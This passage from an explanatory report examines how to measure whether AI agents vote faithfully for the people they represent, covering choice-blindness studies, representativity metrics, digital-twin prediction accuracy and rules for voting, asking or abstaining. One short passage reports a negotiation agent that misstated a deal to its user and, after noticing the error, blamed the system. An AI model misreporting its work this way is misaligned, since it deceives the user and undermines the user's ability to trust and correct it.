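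The strength of a preference matters most when agents can trade votes. After testing their agents on shareholder proposals, the students in Free Systems' class put them in a mock legislature where agents could buy and sell votes for tokens. One student's agent changed sides on the proposal she cared about most, without clear justification. Another agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and spent the tokens on the other two. That student thought the trade reflected his preferences better than anything else the agent did, although a match rate could have counted the sold vote as an error. Free Systems acknowledges that the trade may have been a fluke. Maya's points would also have a weakness, since she might make them up on the spot.

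An agent can also match a person's vote for the wrong reason. Suppose Maya votes no on emissions reporting because of the cost, and her agent votes no because it has inferred that she thinks companies shouldn't concern themselves with the climate. Their votes match here but will differ on the next cheap climate proposal. A fund could test for this by rewriting the proposal so that the reports cost almost nothing and checking whether Maya and her agent both switch to yes. This is safer than comparing their stated reasons, because people can give fluent reasons for choices they never made.

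### Asking Maya whether she agrees

Another standard is endorsement after reflection. The fund shows Maya the vote, the agent's reasons and the arguments on both sides, gives her time to think, and asks whether she stands by the vote. This leaves the final judgment to her and works for trustee votes as well as delegate ones, but people will often endorse a position that wasn't theirs.

For *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) asked people during Sweden's 2010 election campaign to rate 12 statements on which the two main coalitions disagreed, such as whether to raise gasoline taxes. An experimenter then secretly covered 113 participants' answers with a sheet that favoured the other side, changing an average of 6.8 answers per person. When asked to explain some of the altered answers, participants corrected only 22 per cent of them. Afterwards,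 92 per cent accepted a total score that contradicted their original position. Their voting intentions also moved towards the false score by an average of 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.7 points in a group whose answers were not altered.

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) found that 69 per cent of participants missed at least one of two reversals of their stated moral opinions, and that many argued coherently for the opposite of their own view. Wu later used the same method with text written by AI. Fifty people picked the better of two replies, and on some trials the next page presented the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. They missed 91 per cent of the 200 swaps.

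Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), however, ran a similar test in Argentina, described in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, and found no change in voting intentions. People were less confident in the altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. Asking Maya how sure she is about each vote might therefore reveal errors that she would miss if asked only to approve it. In all of these studies, people thought they were looking at their own answers. Maya would know that an agent had voted, which might make her more careful or more likely to defer to it.

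A person's approval is also weak evidence of fidelity if she relies on the agent's own account. In one negotiation in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), the other side offered the agent's user two hats. The agent told the user that the deal included both hats and a ball, and the user approved it. The agent's written reasoning shows that it then recognised the mistake, but in its next message it blamed the system.

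Corrections are ambiguous too. When a HABERMOLT user edits an opinion that an agent wrote, Low and colleagues can't tell whether the agent was wrong or the user has changed her mind. They suggest asking the user. They note that correcting the agent's notes about the user doesn't change the opinions the agent has already submitted.

A fund could measure how much an approval is worth by sometimes showing a member the opposite of the agent's real vote, with equally good reasons, and telling her the truth afterwards. The useful figure is

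P(approves | real vote) − P(approves | reversed vote).

If members approve 90 per cent of the real votes and 80 per cent of the reversed ones, the 90 per cent mostly reflects their willingness to approve.

### Would the result have been the same?

Maya may care less about her ballot than about what the group decides. In the Google DeepMind paper *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) define a good representative as one that can take a person's place without changing the group's decision. Their definition covers discussions as well as votes, so the agent may also have to write for Maya.

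Jarrett and colleagues begin with the idea of an exact copy. Let π\*(*u* | *x*) be the probability that the real participants say *u* in situation *x*, and π̃(*u* | *x*) the same probability after agents have replaced some or all of them. The agents are exact copies if the two are equal for every *u* and *x*. They consider this test too strict, because an agent that writes "this tax is a bad idea" where Maya would have written "I'm against this tax" fails it, even if the group decides the same thing. They also consider it too weak, because an agent that is nearly right at one step of a discussion can alter the draft slightly, everyone then responds to the altered draft, and the errors build up. This can happen only with imperfect copies, since exact ones would produce the same outcomes.

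They then define three classes of agents that could count as equivalent to the real participants:

- Same words. In every situation, the agents say each thing with the same probability as the people would.
- Same next step. Replacing the people leaves the expected value of the next step unchanged, for every decision procedure and every way of valuing situations under consideration.
- Same result. Replacing the people leaves the expected value of the final outcome unchanged, whatever happens along the way.

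Every agent in the same-words class is also in the same-next-step class, and every agent in the same-next-step class is also in the same-result class. If the test allows every conceivable procedure and every way of valuing situations, even a change of tone counts as a difference, so the same-next-step class shrinks to exact copies. The same-result class can remain larger. For example, if tone never affects the value of the outcome, this class includes an agent that expresses the same substance as Maya but writes everything in one fixed style.

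Jarrett and colleagues therefore base their measure on results:

Representativity(π\*, π̃) = max<sub>τ ∈ *T*, *Q* ∈ 𝒬</sub> *L*( E<sub>ω ~ *f*(π\*, τ)</sub>[*Q*(ω)], E<sub>ω ~ *f*(π̃, τ)</sub>[*Q*(ω)] )

Here τ is a decision procedure from the set *T*, ω is the outcome, and *f* gives the probability of each outcome. *Q*, from the set 𝒬, gives the value of the outcome to each participant, and *L* measures the distance between the values expected with the real people and with the agents. The measure is the largest distance that replacing the people with agents can produce, across all procedures in *T* and valuations in 𝒬. Despite the name, a lower number is better and zero is perfect.

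The measure compares probabilities, so it can rank agents differently from the match rate. Suppose Maya's vote decides the outcome and she would vote yes 90 per cent of the time. An agent that votes yes at random 90 per cent of the time gets the best possible score, zero, but matches her only 82 per cent of the time. An agent that always votes yes gets a worse score but matches her 90 per cent of the time. Most people would surely prefer the second agent, because they don't want an agent to reproduce their lapses.

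### The consensus experiment

Jarrett and colleagues tested whether language models can represent individuals, using 1,662 discussions from an earlier British study. In each discussion, a group of three to five people considered a political question, such as whether to tax wealth above £10 million. Each person wrote an opinion, and a language model acting as mediator drafted a consensus statement. Each person then wrote a critique of the draft, and the mediator revised it.

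The agents stood in for people only in writing critiques. Jarrett and colleagues trained two versions of the 2022 language model Chinchilla, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters. Each agent received the person's opinion on the question, the draft, and the person's opinions and critiques on other questions. The people and questions in the test had not appeared in the training data. In trials with the smaller model, agents were much worse at predicting the real critiques when they received demographics instead of the person's opinions and critiques on other questions.

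The researchers then gave the agents' critiques to the mediator and compared the new statements with the originals. Untrained agents significantly lowered people's estimated agreement with the final statement, whether they replaced one person or the whole group. Trained agents lowered it little or not at all. Another language model scored the new statements against the originals. The weakest agent fell 13 per cent short of the best possible score when it replaced one person, and 30 per cent short when it replaced everyone. Jarrett and colleagues think the shortfall is small when one person is replaced because the mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques.

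These results don't carry over easily to a thin record, because every agent had the person's own opinion on the question under discussion. The test also used only one procedure and averaged the differences, whereas the formula uses the worst case. The agreement scores came from a small language model, not from the participants, although according to the paper, human endorsement is the strongest basis for a claim to represent someone.

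### Votes that never decide anything

If the mediator ignores outlying critiques, an agent can misrepresent one person badly without affecting the outcome. This problem is far worse in elections. Suppose 10,000 other members vote on the emissions proposal and each has an even chance of voting yes. The chance of an exact tie, which Maya's vote would break, is about 1 in 125. If each of the others has a 60 per cent chance of voting yes, the chance of a tie is practically zero. Her agent could vote against her on every proposal for years without changing any result, and it would still get a perfect score on an outcome test based on the fund's actual elections.

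The maximum in Jarrett and colleagues' formula can address this problem, because the set of procedures can include one in which Maya's vote alone decides. Any difference between her vote and the agent's would then change the outcome. But this test amounts to comparing the two votes, so looking at outcomes adds almost nothing for one member's ballot. The outcome test is more useful when agents write or bargain, or when they replace many people at once, because thousands of agents with the same slant could each pass when tested alone and still reverse a result together.

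A good outcome can also hide misconduct. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that bargain for people over matters such as refunds and medical bills, notes that benchmarks usually report how often agents reach a deal and how much value they gain. An agent could close every deal and still violate all its legal duties to the person it represents. Maya's agent could likewise cast all ten votes as she wished but also give her private record to one of the companies.

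Researchers can also use outcomes to compare how well different people's agents serve them. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, ran 5,947 discussions in which agents for simulated people divided a budget among four priorities. They measured how close the group's budget came to each person's preferred one:

similarity = 100 − ½ Σ<sub>k</sub> |*p<sub>k</sub>* − *g<sub>k</sub>*|,

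where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the percentage the person wanted for priority *k* and *g<sub>k</sub>* is the percentage the group chose. If Maya wanted shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settled on four equal shares, the similarity would be 80. The group's budget came closer to a person's preference when her agent had instructions to write longer messages, cooperate less, or state her figures. Among the five models, agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least. Two people whose agents understand them equally well can therefore get unequal results.

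### Satisfied people with worse deals

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) offers some evidence, from a market for used goods, on whether people would notice if their agent served them badly. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then negotiated for them without checking back. In the market whose deals the participants later carried out, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

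Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, and nobody knew about the difference. Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. For the same item, they got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers, in a market where the median price was $12.

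Participants rated the fairness of the Opus deals 4.05 on average and the Haiku deals 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. They were slightly more satisfied with the Opus deals, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results (p = 0.345).

This doesn't prove that people can't tell. With only 28 people, the data fit anything from a mild preference for Haiku to three in four people preferring Opus. Someone may also sensibly prefer a worse price for something she really wants. On the other hand, participants saw all four sets of results together. A real customer would see only one, and would find it hard to notice a missing $2.68 without knowing what another agent would have got. Maya would find a wrong vote even harder to notice, since it doesn't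 change any amount she pays or receives.

In Project Deal, an agent also bought one participant the same snowboard he already owned. The agent would have received full marks on a test of how well it predicted his taste, but the purchase still failed him.

Satisfaction often reflects things other than fidelity. In a second experiment, Anthis and colleagues had 746 Americans take part in a discussion themselves, send an agent, and give their views to an AI that wrote the policy alone. On average, participants rated the three processes 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 out of 10. They generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, and their judgments of its accuracy explained almost none of the gap in ratings between sending an agent and taking part. People who used AI more or liked it more were happier with all three processes. Even some participants who liked sending an agent felt that they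 had no agency in the discussion. That is a fair complaint, but it doesn't show that the agent got their views wrong.

*Choose Your Agent* (2026) found a similar desire for control in negotiations. People preferred an AI adviser they could overrule to an agent that acted for them, even when this cost them money. Ratings may also miss deliberate manipulation. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants rated manipulative and neutral AI agents as about equally personalised, sound and informative.

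### When Maya had no view

All the measures that use Maya's ballot assume that it records her views. If she ticked yes on emissions just to finish the form, the agent matched her by luck. The simplest remedy is to let her mark "no view" and to score those proposals separately. Suppose she had a view on only six of the ten proposals, and the agent matched five of them. Its match rate is then 83 per cent on those six, and it cast the other four votes on proposals where she had no view. The original score of eight out of ten included three lucky matches on those four.

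The fund could instead use the answer she gives after learning about the proposal, which is closer to her informed preference. That answer is a fair target only if it doesn't depend much on who briefed her. To check, the fund could randomly assign each member an accurate briefing written by either climate scientists or small manufacturers. If 70 per cent say yes after one briefing and 40 per cent after the other, many members have no single considered answer for an agent to match, and the agent's score would mostly reflect which briefing the fund chose.

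Some checks don't require knowing the correct vote. The fund can rerun the agent with the options in a different order, or on a different model, and see whether its vote changes. If it does, something other than Maya's record decided the vote. A vote that stays the same is weaker evidence that the agent followed her record, because many models share the same default stance, so the fund should also run the agent without the record. If the agent votes yes on the emissions proposal with her record and is just as confident in a yes without it, her record made no difference to the vote.

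## How well do present models predict one person's votes?

In studies of thousands of real people, researchers give a model some of what a person has told them and ask it to predict that person's other answers. With only demographics, even a model from 2026 does little better than predicting the most popular answer for everyone. With hours of the person's own answers on related subjects, it does much better, but it still gets more than a quarter of the answers wrong.

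### Right total, wrong members

Many published results show how well a model predicts a group's total, which is a different task from predicting one member's vote. Suppose 100 members of Maya's fund vote on a proposal and 60 vote yes.

| How the agents vote | Yes votes cast | Members matched |
|---|---|---|
| Yes for everyone | 100 | 60 |
| Yes for 60 members picked at random | 60 | 52 on average |
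| Yes for 60 members picked from their records | 60 | 80 |

The random agents get the total exactly right, but they match only as many members as chance predicts, which is fewer than the agents that always vote yes match. In the last row, the agents correctly predict the votes of 50 yes voters and 30 no voters. Anyone who looked only at the totals would think the second and third sets of agents were equally good.

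For *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), Pew Research Center used Claude Opus 4.6 to build a digital twin of each of several thousand Americans on its survey panel, based on a profile of the person. The largest of the three surveys in the test covered 6,700 people, according to Pew's *Methodology* (2026). Pew compared the twins' totals with the people's across nearly 300 questions and found an average difference of 12 percentage points.

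Large errors in a total also reveal something about individuals. On a yes or no question,

share of people whose twin is wrong ≥ |share of twins saying yes − share of people saying yes|.

Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that in April 2026, 69 per cent of Republicans and people who leaned Republican approved of President Trump's performance, compared with 88 per cent of their twins. At least 19 in every 100 of these twins must therefore have approved when their own person didn't. The gap was larger in Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), where 98 per cent of twins said China benefits more than the United States from trade between them, compared with 42 per cent of people. More than half of the twins were therefore wrong about their own person. A small gap in the totals doesn't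 show that few twins are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

Recent events caused some of the errors. Approval of Trump among all adults fell from 37 per cent in January to 34 per cent in April, but the twins' estimate was 46 per cent in both months. A voting agent could make a similar mistake on a proposal about a scandal from last month, even if Maya's profile was accurate when she wrote it.

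### What a two-hour interview adds

The best evidence that a model can use one person's record comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views on society. The participants then completed the General Social Survey twice, two weeks apart. This long-running questionnaire covers subjects such as politics, religion, family and confidence in institutions. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict each person's answers to 150 of the questions.

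| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Given only age, race, party and similar facts, the model was about one percentage point more accurate than a popularity rule. With the combined record, it closed two-thirds of the gap between that rule's accuracy and the person's own consistency. The combined record also passed the test of rerunning an agent without its record. With demographics only, the model agreed with a version of itself that knew nothing about the person 75 per cent of the time, and with the person 61 per cent. With the combined record, it agreed with the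 uninformed version 64 per cent of the time and with the person 73 per cent.

A shorter interview might do nearly as well. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 per cent of each transcript, the match rate from the interview alone fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. But the remaining 20 per cent came from all parts of a two-hour conversation, so it probably covered more subjects than someone could discuss in 24 minutes. The full interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and enough information to infer the answer to another four in ten. For the other half, the model had to rely on a general impression of the person.

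Park and two of his colleagues have since founded a company that develops simulations of people, so they have an interest in good results. Critics of the 2024 version, which reported accuracy equal to 85 per cent of people's own consistency, couldn't tell how far the interviews had already covered the survey's questions. The revised study checked 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions for overlap and removed 27 survey questions from the test.

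The same participants played five games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. Giving the model their interview and survey answers didn't improve its predictions of what they would do. The average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.29 with those answers and 0.27 with demographics. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The model tended to predict more self-interested, money-maximising choices than people made, whatever information it was given about them.

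### When the new questions differ from the old ones

A larger test, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), found much less benefit from a long record. Its 1,784 participants had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and background, and each took part in one or more of 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and political news. GPT-4.1 read each person's full record, about 128,000 characters, and predicted their answers on 164 outcomes.

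Most of the answers were on scales, so the researchers gave credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − average |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale

If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their twin predicts 6, the accuracy is 0.83. The researchers also measured the item-level correlation, which shows how well the twins' predictions capture differences between people.

| Information the model had | Accuracy | Correlation |
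|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full record predicted people's answers no more closely than 14 demographic facts did (p = 0.37), though it helped modestly in ranking people. If a yes-or-no proposal split both the members and their agents evenly, a correlation of 0.20 would mean that 60 agents in 100 matched their members, compared with 50 by coin toss. Correlations were lower for political outcomes than for others.

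An invented example from the paper shows how a model can get better at ranking people without getting more accurate. One person rates their lack of control over life at 2 out of 7, and another with the same demographics rates theirs at 4. A model with only demographics might answer 3 for both. With full records it might answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still one point off for each. If a fund asked agents for a rating from 1 to 7 and counted anything above 4 as a yes, using the full records would change the second person's vote from a correct no to an incorrect yes.

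The model's answers were also closer to those it gave with no record than to the person's own, the reverse of what Park and colleagues found with their combined record. The more likely explanation is that Peng and colleagues' new studies had less in common with the record. The people in the other study had answered dozens of questions from the same survey the model was predicting, and when that model had to predict what they would do in games, its advantage disappeared. The age of the models may matter less. Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than GPT-4.1, but Peng and colleagues also tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and got their best results overall from GPT-4.1.

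*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar pattern in predictions of personality scores. Several models had low average errors, but their predictions mostly stayed close to typical scores. Only a few combinations of model and trait, most clearly those with GPT-4, produced predictions that reflected the individual.

Organising the record can recover some of the lost information. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) tried this on some of the 88 questions reserved for testing in *Twin-2K-500*, the dataset behind the large test. For each new question, its system works out what the answer might depend on and searches the person's record for relevant evidence. This raised the share of exact matches by GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, from 57.3 to 62.3 per cent. But a search can't find evidence about emissions reporting if Maya's record has none.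 Simply shortening the record has had mixed results, according to *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026). Summaries of interviews lost very little accuracy, but a summary of the 500 answers did worse than the full set.

### Votes on policies and budgets

Few of these questions were votes. In an earlier study by Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), people chose between real policies. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers compared pairs of proposals drawn from 67 in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, making 8,719 choices in all. The study is also the first chapter of Gudiño-Rosero's thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026). Augmented democracy is the idea that software agents could let citizens decide on separate policies instead of choosing a party's whole programme.

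The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers and tested them on the other half. The models received each test volunteer's political orientation, age, sex, education and location, but none of their choices. The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, predicted 76.7 per cent of choices correctly, and GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted 70.4 per cent.

The models' predictions drew on more than party loyalty. In 21 of 24 comparisons, they beat a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always prefer Lula's proposals and people on the right always prefer Bolsonaro's. They were also right 65 to 77 per cent of the time when both proposals came from the same candidate, where the rule can't make a prediction.

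But they couldn't have learned much about particular people, because they had only each person's demographics and political orientation. A popularity rule, which picks whichever of two of Lula's proposals more people in the training half preferred, would also have been a harder baseline to beat, as it was in the Chilean study.

The models were more impressive at predicting the group's preferences. The researchers gave each proposal a win rate,

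*W<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>j</sub> *w<sub>ij</sub>* / Σ<sub>j</sub> (*w<sub>ij</sub>* + *w<sub>ji</sub>*),

where *w<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of times people chose proposal *i* over proposal *j*. Win rates from a random 5 per cent of volunteers, about 13 people, explained roughly 30 per cent of the variation in the full group's win rates. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other volunteers raised this to about 75 per cent. An election organiser could find that useful, but it doesn't mean the model would have voted correctly for any one of the volunteers.

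The thesis doesn't repeat the individual test with newer models. Its next study builds agents for Swiss members of parliament from their legislative records and combines them to represent whole parties. On twelve projects that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026, the agents' joint statements often covered more of the views within a party than its official communications did, mainly for parties of the left and centre. This study measures how well a statement reflects disagreements within a group and doesn't compare the agents' output with individual votes.

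Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Voting*, did give models information about individual voters. They used the votes of 180 students on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs on city projects in Zurich. The students chose among 24 projects, one for each combination of four districts, three categories and two costs. GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 70B received a description of each student's favourite categories and home district, and of how much district, category and cost mattered to that student. Though short, the description covered every feature on which the projects differed.

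In one version, each voter picked five projects, and the researchers compared the student's set *A* with the agent's set *B* using the Jaccard index:

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If three of the five picks are the same, the two sets contain seven different projects, so *J* is 3/7, or 0.43. Random picks would give an average *J* of about 0.13. Descriptions of the students brought the models' votes closer to the students' votes and reduced some biases. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't improve accuracy. The order of the projects and the voting method also affected the results. Both models are now old, so the study is better evidence about what to put in a record than about what current models can do.

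Fulay and colleagues propose asking investors how they would vote on existing shareholder proposals and checking whether models can predict their answers. The Stanford class ran a small version of that test, and its agents matched 62 per cent of votes.

### Whose votes models get wrong more often

In the Brazilian study, all six models predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives or centrists, and people with a college education more accurately than those without. Liberals were overrepresented in the data, but the difference remained after the researchers retrained the models on equal numbers from each group. In the United States, Peng and colleagues found twins more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate political views. On Pew's surveys, the average error was 16.1 points for Republicans and 13.6 for Democrats, and 15.1 for Black adults and 12.5 for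 White adults. These are errors in each group's totals, so they don't measure how often a particular Republican's twin was wrong.

Some people are harder to predict because members of their group disagree more with each other. In April 2026, 5 per cent of Democrats and people leaning Democratic approved of Trump, so anyone who guessed that a Democrat didn't approve would have been right 95 per cent of the time. Anyone who guessed that a Republican did approve would have been right 69 per cent of the time. A model given only someone's party would therefore predict Democrats' answers to this question much more accurately, without being biased towards them.

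Models can also exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. Pew's twins tended to do this, according to *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026). This is worst for people who disagree with most of their group.

A richer record of a person narrows several of the gaps between groups. Park and colleagues measured the difference in match rate between the groups the model predicted best and worst.

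| Groups compared by | Gap with demographics | Gap with interview and survey answers | Gap in people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 points | 5.2 points | 5.2 points |
| Education | 6.9 points | 2.7 points | 3.5 points |
| Income | 3.7 points | 2.6 points | 3.9 points |

With the combined record, the remaining gaps were no larger than the gaps in how consistently people answered when asked twice, so they could come from unstable answers rather than from the model. But the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points, and the interview alone widened the racial gap by 1.8 points. People who have told an agent very little get none of the benefit, and the evidence from demographics alone suggests that their education will then affect how well the agent represents them.

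### People who decide for others

Relatives who make medical decisions for a patient face much the same task as a voting agent. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), Shalowitz and colleagues pooled earlier studies and found that surrogates predicted patients' treatment choices about 68 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5's figure is 72.8 per cent, but the two figures come from different questions, so they don't show that the model predicts strangers' choices better than people predict their relatives'.

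Three tests of AI models show how misleading such a ranking can be.

| Test | With personal information | Without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers, Park and colleagues | 72.8% | 59.3% | 13.5 points |
| Choices between lotteries, Ellis and Huang | 74% | 65% | 9 points |
| New studies, Peng and colleagues | 74.8% | 73.4% | 1.4 points |

Personal information helped least on the test with the highest score. That score is high partly because the test gives credit for near misses. Random guessing got only 35 per cent of the survey questions right, because they often had more than two possible answers, whereas it would get half of the lottery choices right. The gains aren't strictly comparable either, since a point is easier to gain on some questions than on others. Dividing each score by people's own consistency doesn't make the scores comparable, because always giving the most common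 answer on the General Social Survey would earn a normalised accuracy of 0.75 without any information about the individual.

The choice of questions can also change which model looks better, because models can be accurate on different questions. Pew ran one of its surveys with both GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists the questions on which each came within five points of the real result, and the two lists have little overlap.

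The 68 per cent figure for surrogates should also be compared with a baseline. If half of all patients wanted each treatment, a relative who was right 68 per cent of the time would know something useful about the patient, but if 80 per cent wanted it, the relative would be right more often by always saying yes. When relatives don't know what the patient would want, they may also go by what they would want for themselves, much as a model may fall back on its default stance.

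A fair comparison would ask a relative and a model to predict the same patient's answers to the same questions. The researchers would report how often guessing the most common answer would have been right, and ask the patients again later to see how many had changed their minds. They would also need to test the model twice, once with only what a hospital would have on file and once with a long interview, because a relative has shared years of life with the patient and a model given only the patient's age and diagnosis would have much less information.

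## When should the agent vote, ask or abstain?

If 31 per cent of members with Maya's record would vote yes on the emissions proposal, her agent predicts that she would vote no, with a 69 per cent chance of being right. The agent can cast that vote, ask her, or leave the item blank. The best choice depends on how bad a wrong vote would be and how much trouble asking would cause her.

### A rule for one vote

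Let *p* be the chance that the predicted vote is right. Count a right vote as +1, a blank as 0 and a wrong vote as −*L*. If the agent votes without asking, its average score is

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*),

which is better than a blank when

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*).

If a wrong vote does as much harm as a right vote does good, *L* is 1, and the agent should vote whenever *p* is above 0.5, however slightly. If a wrong vote does three times as much harm, the threshold rises to 0.75, and an agent that is 69 per cent sure should leave the item blank.

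Asking costs Maya time and attention. Let *c* be that cost in the same units, so that *c* = 0.2 means that five questions cost her as much as one right vote is worth. If her answer always produces the right vote, asking scores 1 − *c*. That beats voting on the prediction when

*p* < 1 − *c* / (1 + *L*),

which becomes *p* < 1 − *c*/2 when *L* is 1.

| Loss from a wrong vote (*L*) | Voting beats a blank if *p* is above | Asking beats voting if *p* is below (*c* = 0.2) |
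|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 3 | 75% | 95% |
| 9 | 90% | 98% |

At 69 per cent, the agent should ask Maya in every row. Asking is also better than leaving the item blank whenever *c* is below 1, so an agent whose principal always answered would have little reason to abstain. But *c* depends on the item, and Maya may be willing to spend a minute to get the vote on emissions right but not the vote on an auditor she has never heard of. For the auditor, *c* could be above 1, and the agent should then choose between voting on its prediction and leaving the item blank.

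Maya won't always reply. If she answers half the time, and an unanswered question annoys her as much as an answered one, the agent annoys her twice as much for each answer it gets. With *L* = 1 and *c* = 0.2, the agent should then ask only when *p* is below 0.8.

Her answers may also be unreliable. If people make mistakes as often as Jenke and King's survey respondents may have done, one answer matches a person's settled leaning about 87 per cent of the time. The agent should then ask her only when *p* is below 0.87 − *c*/2, or 0.77, even if she always replies. Above that, asking is not worthwhile.

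### Reasons to leave an item blank

*L* = 1 is a natural starting point for a vote, because a right vote moves the margin by one in the direction Maya wants and a wrong vote moves it by one the other way. An agent that is right 60 per cent of the time therefore adds 0.2 votes to her side on average, while a blank adds nothing, so being unsure is not enough of a reason to abstain.

However, a wrong vote can do harm beyond its effect on the count. Maya might hardly notice a missed vote but be very upset to find herself on record against something she supports, especially if colleagues could see it. The agent could ask her once how many right votes would make up for one wrong one, and use the answer as *L* for the whole ballot. Leaving a proposal blank can also have the same effect as voting no, if the proposal needs a yes from the holders of a majority of all shares.

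The agent may also lack authority. Your neighbour may know exactly how you would vote, but she still can't fill in your ballot. A high *p* also doesn't remove the duty to ask about conflicting instructions, as in the *Gardenhire* case. Maya could authorise the agent in advance by telling it to vote on its best guess whenever it is, say, 80 per cent sure and she hasn't replied.

Shared errors are harder to deal with, because the agent can't detect them by looking at one member. Suppose 1,000 members have records like Maya's and the agent votes no for all of them. If 690 of them want a no, the agent gets 310 people wrong, but the block still votes the way most of them want. If the 69 per cent instead reflects doubt about what people with such records mean by "transparency", there is a 31 per cent chance that nearly all 1,000 votes are wrong. The average score per vote is the same in both cases,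 so a rule applied to one vote at a time gives the same answer. The fund is better placed than a single agent to notice the second case and tell its agents to abstain.

The rule also assumes there is a right vote to predict, but there isn't one if Maya has no view and would have skipped the item.

### When the agent is too sure

The thresholds work only if *p* is accurate. Suppose an agent starts from the model's own stance and assumes a 95 per cent chance that Maya would vote yes. After reading her record, it still puts the chance at about 93 per cent, which is above the 90 per cent threshold for asking, so it votes yes without contacting her. With *L* = 1, it expects to score about 0.85. If the true chance is 31 per cent, it will average −0.38, which is worse than leaving the vote blank. An agent that started at 80 per cent would end at 73 per cent and would ask her.

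Overconfidence is harmful mainly because it makes the agent ask too rarely. When *L* is 1, an agent that claims 95 per cent confidence but is right 65 per cent of the time still does better by voting than by casting a blank. But it scores only 0.3, when asking would have scored 0.8.

A fund could correct this by replacing the agent's stated confidence with its past match rate on votes where it claimed to be about as sure. But the fund only knows what members wanted if they voted or replied. Those members probably care more about the ballot than the silent members do, and the silent members are the ones the agent will be voting for.

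### Do models notice what a record leaves open?

An agent can't ask about a gap that it hasn't noticed. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice such gaps. They gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b lists of ranked preferences, and asked pairs of similar questions about each list. The list settled the answer to only one question in each pair. For the other question, a reply counted as correct only if it said that the answer couldn't be determined.

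The models did much worse on the unsettled questions, with accuracy near zero in several settings. They did best when an item was missing from a list and worst when nothing was missing but the preferences still implied no answer. For example, if Maya ranks four goals, her ranking doesn't settle whether she would prefer a package with her first and fourth goals or one with her second and third. In such cases, all four models nearly always picked the package with the top-ranked item, even when that package contained only that item and the other contained 20. They rarely mentioned that they had made an assumption. Giving them credit when they did mention it hardly changed the results.

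Hosseini and his co-authors also tried giving the models "there is not enough information to decide" as one of several choices. The models then detected unsettled questions more often, though how much more depended on the task. On one task, the option helped Gemini, but Claude also chose it when the list settled the answer. Even without the option, GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b often stopped searching too early and declared two items impossible to compare when the stated preferences ranked them. A voting agent that can abstain could likewise do so on items that Maya's record settles.

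When the models could write and run code, they stopped making mistakes on long lists, but they still made this one. On the packages, they wrote their assumption into the program and were wrong every time. A fund that uses separate software to compare *p* with a threshold would have the same problem, because the software can't correct an assumption the model already used to calculate *p*.

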